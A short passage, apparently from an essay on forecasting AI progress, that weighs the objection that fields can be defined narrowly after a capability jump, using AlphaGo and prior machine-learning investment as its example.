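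An objection that is harder to answer is that, after any jump, one can define the field so narrowly that hardly anyone seems to have been working on it. Go looks neglected in 2015 if one counts only the people who wrote Go programs, but AlphaGo's neural networks came from machine learning, in which Google and Facebook were already investing heavily.
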